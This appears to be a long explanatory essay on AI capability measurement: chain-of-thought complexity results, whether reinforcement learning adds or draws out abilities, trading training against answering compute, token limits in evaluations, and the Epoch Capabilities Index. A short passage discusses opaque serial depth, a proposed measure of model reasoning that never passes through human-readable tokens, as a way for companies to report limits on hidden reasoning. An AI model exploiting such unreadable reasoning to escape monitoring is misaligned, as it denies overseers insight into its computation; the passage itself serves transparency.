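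*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that a Transformer can reproduce any circuit of T gates if it writes out T steps. It computes one gate per step and writes the output as a token, which later steps read as if it were part of the question. Each step can therefore use the model's full depth. This result allows a different model for each question length, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one model for all lengths.

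Li and colleagues also show that a very short chain adds no computational power. Ten steps with two possible tokens each give 1,024 possible chains, and a wide circuit can try them all at once and keep the one the model would write, with no extra depth. With about log n steps, the number of possible chains is still polynomial, so the model remains inside TC0. This is a tighter limit than L, although it covers only models that store numbers without an exponent.

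### How large the gain is

For a list of any given length, a model with enough layers can match one that writes out steps while answering at once. Doubling the list from 1,024 instructions to 2,048 raises the number of rounds from 10 to 11, so the model needs about 10% more parameters if its layers stay the same size. In principle, then, the compute-equivalent gain from writing out steps on the cup task is finite and grows slowly with the length of the list.

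The gain is much larger if developers keep the number of layers fixed and only make them wider. A model without enough layers has to combine a group of instructions at once, and the simplest way is to look up the answer for each possible combination. A group of four has 120^4, or about 207 million, combinations, and a group of ten has about 6 × 10^20. More efficient circuits need fewer gates, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, the width still has to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the list.

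Even this gain is finite for lists of any given length. No model of fixed depth and polynomial width can handle lists of every length, and adding depth only raises the length at which the model fails. The gain is therefore unbounded only on a test whose questions can be arbitrarily long. Actual benchmarks have a longest question, so the gain on them is finite.

Many practical lists are also short enough to combine by pairing. A model with 32 layers could combine about 4 billion instructions if it used every layer for one round of pairing. If such a model fails on a list of 20, the number of layers can't be the whole explanation.

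Writing out steps uses compute at inference, which measures of training compute leave out. A model that writes the running arrangement for 1,024 instructions needs over 1,000 passes to answer, instead of one. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes with a large Transformer probably impractical, so their equivalence with P is a result about what is possible in principle and gives little indication of what users can run in practice.

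### Which results rest on unproved conjectures

The claim that no fixed depth is enough for the cups depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, at least for models whose precision grows with log n. If the two classes were equal, one depth with polynomial width would handle lists of every length, and in theory this task would not require written steps. The broader claim that some problem in P needs steps requires only the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P. Nobody has proved either assumption.

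Part of the case doesn't depend on a conjecture. Transformers usually run on 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, however long the text is. Li and colleagues proved that, without writing out steps, a model with such constant precision can solve only problems in AC0, which has the same gates as TC0 except for MAJORITY. AC0 circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, and they can't solve the cups problem either. If the same model writes out polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem in P. These theorems apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and they don't give that length for a particular model.

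The conjecture about TC0 seems to be still open, although AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow covered those results on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Its post *Open No More* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, including a proof that random choices add no power to computation with very little memory. That result concerns L, a class that contains NC1, and does not show whether TC0 is smaller than either class.

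Later in October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, which still grows faster than any polynomial. The refutation doesn't directly affect TC0, but it shows that a widely used conjecture can be false.

The closest result came in November, when Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes, because circuits restricted to algebra may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits.

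Progress on TC0 itself is slower. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, studied circuits with two layers of threshold gates, which are weighted versions of MAJORITY. For a decade, the best proven lower bounds on the number of such gates needed to solve some problem had been below n². Separating TC0 from NC1 would require proving that some problem in NC1 can't be solved with any polynomial number of gates at any fixed depth.

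In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains why proofs of this kind are hard. Proving P ≠ NP would require showing, among other things, that no possible set of weights lets a neural network solve a problem such as finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would likewise have to cover every possible circuit, including the ones nobody has thought of.

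### What training finds

The theorems concern what some setting of a model's parameters can compute. Training may never find that setting, so a model can fail at a task that its design allows.

Li and colleagues trained small Transformers in three ways to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects. Some models saw only the final answer. Others saw the running products, meaning the combined rearrangement after each step, as a chain of thought. A third group had to predict the running product at every position but could not read its earlier predictions, so it had the same information in training but no written steps to use. Only the models with a chain of thought did well. The others mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5 at random.

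He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how much a model can do in one pass. Each answer was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Four-layer models with a chain of thought were always right on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

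Models that had to answer immediately followed only the beginning of the list, even when they were trained to give the running product at every position. Models with two layers stayed correct for about 8 items, those with four layers for about 30 and those with eight for about 110. Combining items in pairs, once per layer, would cover 4, 16 and 256 items. The shallower models did better than this, probably because a layer can combine more than two items, but the eight-layer model did worse. The number of items grew roughly with the square of the depth instead of doubling with each layer. Three depths are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one held, a 32-layer model would follow roughly 2,000 items, compared with 4 billion for pairing.

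Another of their experiments more clearly separates tasks a model cannot do from tasks it could do but did not learn. For a different set of 60 operations, complexity theory guarantees that a shallow circuit can always find the answer. Training did not find such a solution, and the models without a chain of thought were right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128 items. They had learned the part of the answer that depends only on how often each operation occurs, and they guessed the rest among four possibilities.

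Shortening the chain also failed in training. When He and colleagues trained models to write only every second running product, or fewer, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. A four-layer model can follow about 30 items in one pass, so it should easily be able to combine two new items with the last product. The difficulty was therefore probably in learning the computation.

A model learning parity must predict whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. If only 20 of 100 positions count and the model isn't told which, there are about 5 × 10^20 possible choices. A choice that is wrong by one position predicts the answer no better than chance, so training gets no signal from being nearly right. If the training data include the parity after each relevant position, each step depends only on the previous parity and one new digit. Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that a one-layer Transformer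 can learn parity in a single update when trained on these intermediate answers, whereas training on final answers alone takes a very large number of updates.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) also argues that a chain of thought lets a Transformer learn from fewer examples, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can produce a chain that works on problems longer than those in training. The theoretical figure for the cups, a few extra layers, is therefore far too low as a practical estimate of the gain in effective compute, because a laboratory that used the larger model without steps would also have to find a way to train it.

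### Current models without visible steps

He et al. tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on the rearrangement problem, described in words as rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the largest model was right 62% of the time on lists of 4 and 29% on lists of 8. Without the chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. But the models did equally badly without a chain on the easier sets of operations, where a shallow circuit could solve lists of any length. A list of 4 also needs only two rounds of pairing. The result is therefore better evidence of what these models have learned than of the limits of one pass.

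On ordinary mathematics, the researchers replaced the model's finished chain of thought with filler and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, the accuracy of four models of different sizes fell by 52 to 60 points, and they still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. The largest model solved the most without its chain, but accuracy fell by about the same amount at every size. These drops probably overstate the role of the chain somewhat, because the models had learned to answer after long reasoning, not after meaningless text.

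In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested stronger models by asking for an immediate answer. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that take a typical AIME participant about 3.5 minutes. This length had been doubling about every nine months, though a model had estimated the human times. He also found that some recent models did better when filler, such as counting, followed the problem. This is possible in theory because filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, though not more steps in sequence, but the models may instead be sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

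Models' ability to do tasks without writing out steps is still rising, but more slowly than their ability to do tasks with them. Redwood Research's follow-up, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the length of task models can do without a chain of thought doubles in roughly a year. The doubling time in individual subjects ranges from 246 to 387 days, or 1.9- to 2.8-fold growth a year. METR's time horizon for software tasks, on which models can write out their reasoning, doubled every 182 days, or about 4-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the two trends come from different kinds of task, and some of the questions without steps test factual recall as well as reasoning. Redwood Research says the trends split after GPT-4 because most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

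Future designs may blur the difference between answering at once and writing out steps, because a model can feed its hidden numbers back through its own layers many times before it produces a word. Work by He and colleagues shows that a fixed number of such loops leaves the model as limited as a single pass, but loops can replace written steps if their number grows with the length of the question. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of operations in a model that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a specific procedure for measuring it, which AI companies could use to report how much unwritten step-by-step reasoning their architectures allow.

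## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

Space to write out its reasoning helps a model only if it writes the right steps. Reinforcement learning makes good chains of thought more likely, but researchers disagree about whether it also adds new abilities. Some think the base model could already produce the right chain occasionally, and that training only makes it do so reliably. Others think the trained model solves problems that the base model never would.

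The size of the gain depends on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones. If a base model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, the training was equivalent to using 50 times as much inference compute on that problem. If the base model never solves it, no amount of inference compute can replace the training.

### How length multiplies the attempts

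Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the base model gets each step right half the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. The base model then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, since 0.5^10 is 1/1,024. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds about one time in three. The table gives the average number of attempts per success.

| Steps in the problem | Attempts at 50% per step | Attempts at 90% per step | Saving |
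|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.9 | 360-fold |
| 20 | 1 million | 8.2 | 130,000-fold |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 68 | 16-billion-fold |

The training has the same effect on each step in every row, so the amount of answering compute it is worth grows only because the problems get longer. In principle, this amount is always finite, because a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero and the base model would eventually write any solution by chance. But nobody can pay for a trillion attempts at one problem, and experiments stop at about 1,000, so a base model that "never" solves a problem in an experiment could have a true success rate of one in a million.

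Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the right answer. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, a computer can discard the 1,023 failures. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of the thousand answers is right. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the same mistake turns up more than once, because the right answer appears only about once. The trained model is right one time in three, so its most common answer is probably correct. If nobody can check the answers, extra attempts may therefore not help even on the ten-step problem.

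### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that base models already have the abilities that reinforcement learning seems to add. It compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

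In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on other problems from the same collection and on MATH500, which is easier. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Olympiad problems, 1 attempt | Olympiad problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
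| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the score with one attempt, but the score with 256 attempts fell as training went on. Little of the later improvement carried over to new problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while accuracy on the olympiad test problems rose by only 3.2 points.

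The overlap in the problems the models solved also suggests that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

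A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 of the 30 problems as easy to guess, and the pattern stayed the same. They also read the chains of thought for the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid chain for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of its six. Guessing can't explain the results in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

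The sampling settings could bias the result in the other direction. In these experiments, the models chose each token only from the most likely candidates, which together had 95% of the probability. If a solution needs a token outside that group, the model can't write it in any number of attempts. A base model might solve some of the problems it missed under looser settings, though it would also write more nonsense.

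Two later experiments agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved 60% of them with four attempts and all of them with 64. The gain on these problems was therefore equivalent to at most a 64-fold increase in answering compute, and usually much less. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result. A one-problem difference means little by itself, and the team presents the finding as decisive only for its own training recipe.

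### Why training on short problems can help with long ones

There is a simple reason to expect reinforcement learning to stay within the base model's reach. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer i gets a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the method adjusts the model according to

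A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight answers is right, it gets about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the right one. If all eight are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems beyond a model's abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that methods of this kind cannot make progress if the base model never produces a right answer.

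But the training problems can be easier than the ones the model has to solve later. In the example above, the base model solves a three-step problem once in eight attempts, which is often enough for GRPO to learn from. If practice on such problems raises accuracy to 90% per step, the forty-step problem needs 68 attempts instead of a trillion. The model can then solve problems that were impractical before, even though it learned only from answers it could already produce.

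Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a Llama model 25 ways to transform a string of letters, such as removing repeated letters, and gave each a meaningless name. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two transformations in a row, and tested it on transformations left out of that stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three transformations, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single transformations left accuracy near zero on both.

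More attempts widened the gap on hard problems. On problems with five transformations, the trained model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two transformations, its lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. In the forty-step example, the gap widens as it did on the hard problems. The trained model leads by only 1.5 points with one attempt, but after 1,024 attempts it has almost certainly succeeded and the base model has almost certainly failed. Tests on which base models already do well therefore can't settle the dispute.

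Other work also finds that a model's gains depend on what it practises. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked mathematics problems also improved on chains of three, where the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 40% to 69%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

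#### Shortcuts that the base model rarely writes

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small Transformer on invented rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, which let them check every step it wrote. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems on these levels within 16 attempts.

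The model learned to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps. They also depended on pretraining, because a model that had rarely seen several reductions in a row never reliably developed them.

The same effect appeared in Qwen3-4B, a much larger model that had learned from ordinary text. The task was to simplify logic circuits within a token limit. There were four levels of 40 circuits each, all too long to solve one step at a time. With 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits on the four levels. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per circuit.

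However, the token limit created much of this gap. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so a longer limit might have let it solve many of the others by the slow route. The size of the gain therefore depends on how the starting model is allowed to use extra compute. The gain would be enormous if measured in extra attempts, but might be modest if measured in tokens per answer.

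#### How much of the dispute is about words

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge from reinforcement learning. They taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the model that had been taught both strategies chose the right one for each puzzle and scored at least 95%. The models that had been taught only one levelled off at about 60% and 50%.

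Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models get better at chaining steps, but they count this as improving an old strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. The two groups agree on much of what happens, and the label doesn't matter for effective compute. When a ten-step skill becomes reliable enough for forty steps, the earlier model would need an impractically large number of attempts to match it.

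It is less clear whether longer training adds abilities. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. According to *What Broke & Why*, the recipe uses more training steps, a broad mix of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model, an earlier copy that training keeps the model close to. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives some support, reporting that another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% after training seemed to have levelled off. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained for longer on a single collection of problems, so the variety of tasks may matter as much as the number of steps.

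A few worked solutions from a teacher model can also change the result. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. In a second version, they identified problems that each model could barely solve or just failed to solve, gave it the teacher's solutions to 20 of them before reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. Some of this gain comes from the teacher, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can achieve alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that the conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suits the task.

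### Getting more from the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes good answers more likely, better sampling from the base model should have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power, which favours answers that are likely as a whole.

Suppose a model can write three two-letter answers: "ab" with probability 40%, and "ba" and "bb" with 30% each. "ab" is the most likely answer, but the model starts with "b" 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to favour likely text, sharpens the choice of one token at a time, here one letter. A temperature of 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power before rescaling, and the model would then write "ab" only 16% of the time. Applying the same power to the probabilities of whole answers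 would make it write "ab" 61% of the time.

Nobody can list all possible long answers, so Karan and Du used a search. Their program picks a random point in an answer, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how likely the base model is to produce the old and new versions. The program needs no answer key, so it doesn't have to recognise the right attempt.

On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with the search and 78.5% after GRPO. The search generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so roughly 9 times the answering compute matched nearly all of the gain from training. Most of the gain needed even less, since a low temperature alone reached 69.0% with no extra compute. The multiplier grows with the length of the answer, so with the same settings, an answer ten times longer would take 88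 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of the method that is 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

On harder problems, Karan and Du's search did not match reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the search to Qwen3-4B, which then scored 9.6% on the 2024 AIME and 13.8% on the 2025 AIME. Ordinary sampling scored 10.0% and 9.6%, and the trained model scored about 23% on both. With the search, nearly twice as many answers ended without a result.

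Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. The base model could evidently do most of the work but did not make the few choices that led to it.

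The base model could still catch up with the trained model by making more attempts, if an answer key was used to check them. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model solved 30% in 16 attempts, while the trained model solved 19% in one. The trained model's answers were also twice as long, so part of its single-attempt lead came from using more compute to answer.

### Answering compute as a second quantity

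These experiments compare two uses of compute, training and answering, so the baseline score must be a function of both. Let f(C, T) be the older method's score with training compute C and answering compute T, and let g(C, T) be the new method's score. The gain in training compute is the m that solves f(m × C, T) = g(C, T), and the gain in answering compute is the n that solves f(C, n × T) = g(C, T). Either gain can exist without the other. For example, if the older model stops improving after a certain number of tokens, n may not exist, even though a larger training run would have reached the new score.

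In 2021, Andy Jones measured the trade between training compute and compute spent on choosing moves, using programs that learned the board game Hex. With ten times more training compute, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much compute to choose its moves. The trade stopped working once a program chose its moves with almost no search, because it had no more of that compute to save.

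The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated similar rates for language models. He estimates that ten times more reinforcement learning improves scores as much as three times more answering compute, and that 1,000 times more answering compute is worth about 100 times more training compute. At Jones's rate, only 225 times more answering compute would have the same effect, so the exchange seems less favourable in language than in Hex.

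Ord's "three times" is rounded from the square root of ten, so matching 1,000 times more answering compute would take a million times more reinforcement learning. His two rates together imply that a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning would improve a model only as much as a hundred-fold increase in pretraining. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make good use of much longer chains of thought. Developers pay for those longer chains every time someone asks a question, whereas they pay for training only once.

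Longer answers could also explain part of the poor rate. If answers get longer in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. Developers could slow this growth by limiting the length of answers during training, so the rate may depend on how they train the model.

Ord's rates are rough averages over a range where more compute of either kind still helps, so they don't show whether a base model given enough tokens would match a reasoning model on every problem. Reinforcement learning may also raise the score at which extra tokens stop helping, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. A base model can't reach scores above its own limit by using more tokens, so no exchange rate applies to them.

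### How token limits change measured progress

Testers usually stop an AI agent after a fixed number of tokens, which affects the results. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute gave leading models much larger token budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and other fields. Models solved about 8% of the shorter cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

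Agents use thousands of tokens on work that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails one may simply have run out of tokens.

The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to improve. The institute estimates time horizons for cybersecurity, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The institute had found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, so 20 times more answering compute lengthened them as much as about 13 months of progress. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. This fits the METR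 researchers' suggestion that using additional tokens well is a separate skill.

A new model's gain over an old one depends on the token limit, even on a single set of tasks. Two analysts could use the same models and tests and find different rates of progress because one stopped the agents earlier. Although newer models did better on average, they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

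On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On tests like HealthBench, a model can't match a better-trained one by using more tokens.

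## How many skills are combined into one index

Companies and forecasters usually want one figure per model, even when gains differ from test to test. How they combine the tests can decide which method looks better. Suppose method A improves mathematics as much as 100 times more training compute would, but makes no difference to recall, which is a multiplier of 1. Method B improves both skills as much as 5 times more compute would.

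| Way of averaging the two gains | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 50.5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 10 | 5 |
| Geometric mean, 80% of the weight on recall | 2.5 | 5 |

The 2.5 is 100^0.2 × 1^0.8. Method B overtakes method A once recall has more than about 65% of the weight.

### Why ratios need a geometric mean

Even when all skills have equal weight, the ordinary mean can rank two methods differently depending on which one is the baseline. If method A has 20 times method B's gain in mathematics and a fifth of B's gain in recall, A's gains relative to B's average 10.1. B's gains relative to A's are a twentieth in mathematics and 5 times in recall, which average about 2.5, so each method appears better than the other. The geometric means of the same ratios are 2 and 0.5, so A is twice as good whichever method is the baseline.

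In 1986, Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean for summarizing computer benchmarks. Manufacturers would report how many times faster their machine ran each of several programs than a reference machine, then average the ratios. With an arithmetic mean, changing the reference machine could change which computer ranked first. The geometric mean gives the same ranking for every reference. For effective compute, the older method whose curve is the baseline serves as the reference.

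However, choosing the geometric mean doesn't settle how much weight recall should get. Economists who measure prices weight each item by how much people spend on it, as the next section describes.

### Rankings from several tests

An analyst might try to avoid the problem by using only the models' rank order on each test, not the size of each gain.

| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
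| Mathematics | P | Q | R |
| Programming | Q | R | P |
| Recall | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on two of the three tests, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so a majority vote among the tests produces no winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. His theorem concerns voters who rank candidates, but it applies equally to tests that rank three or more models. No rule for combining rankings can always produce a consistent order and also satisfy three mild conditions. If every test puts P above Q, the combined ranking must too. The combined order of P and Q must depend only on how the tests order those two models. And no single test may always determine the combined ranking.

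Averaging the ranks breaks the condition about P and Q. Suppose P beats Q on two tests and loses on a third, so P has the better average rank. An analyst then adds two weak models that finish last on the first two tests but place between Q and P on the third. P's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and Q's are 2, 2 and 1. Q now has the better average rank, although neither model has changed.

An index can avoid the theorem's result by using the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But then someone has to decide how many points in recall make up for ten points in mathematics.

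### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses a statistical model to put all its tests on a common scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates one ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each test:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A model whose ability is one unit higher than the difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3, so a test with a steeper slope separates models of similar ability more sharply.

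The paper's data cover 179 models and 38 tests but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. The researchers searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores, with a small penalty on extreme values, and did not fill in the missing scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through a third. If an old model and a newer one both have scores on test 1, and the newer one and the newest both have scores on test 2, the fit can place the oldest and newest models on the same scale. The researchers dropped models with three scores or fewer because they provide too few links.

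The links are weakest for the newest and hardest tests. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, the data show that it is hard but give little information about how hard. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for these tests are probably too high.

#### What a point means

The scale's zero and unit have to be chosen, because the scores don't determine them. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope, for example, would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and the scale has no maximum.

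On the paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. That difference raises a score from 50% to 70% on a test with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 93% on a test with a slope of 3.

The paper also translates ability into METR's time horizon. One unit of ability corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer, so one public point corresponds to a horizon about 17% longer. This conversion fits the data fairly well, but equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going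 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

#### How old scores move

A model's index value can change after its release. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models and tests, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. Gemini 3 Flash leads GPT-5.2 by 152.9 to 152.0 in an Epoch AI table whose newest models date from December 2025, but GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 151.7 in Epoch AI's table from the following summer.

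Both gaps are well inside the margin of error, so the reversal matters little for anyone choosing between the two models. It does show that Arrow's condition about P and Q can fail in practice, since results for other models affect the comparison. New test results for the two models or a change in the statistical method could also have contributed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one such change in method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets analysts compare two models directly.

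#### Weights that nobody chose

Nobody assigns weights to skills in the ECI, but the choice of tests determines how much each skill counts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. In the example with methods A and B, splitting the recall test in two would give recall two thirds of the total weight and lower A's geometric mean from 10 to 4.6, below B's 5.

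Using results on individual questions avoids this problem, because how the questions are grouped no longer matters. Epoch AI used such results to build the mathematics index in its study of accelerating progress. But a topic with more questions still counts for more, and many test makers don't publish question-level results. According to the paper, its own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

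### From the index to a sixfold yearly gain

The same paper uses its ability scale to estimate how fast methods improve. It assumes that ability rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

ability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To separate them, the researchers compared models within Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The four models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute, so differences in their ability should come from compute alone. The three estimates of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units of ability, or 9 points on the public scale.

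With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for every model with known compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

The result depends heavily on k. The yearly gain would be 4-fold with Llama 2's value alone and 20-fold with Llama 3.1's. Including statistical error, it could be anywhere from 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

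The straight line also makes every gain finite. If a new method let a model write proofs that an older model couldn't write with any amount of compute, the model's ability would rise only a little, because the proof test is one of 38. The formula would then convert that rise into a finite multiple of compute. The sixfold figure therefore can't show whether any gain was unbounded. The formula also assumes that gains don't change with scale, which the researchers had too little data to check.

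### Anthropic's and METR's versions

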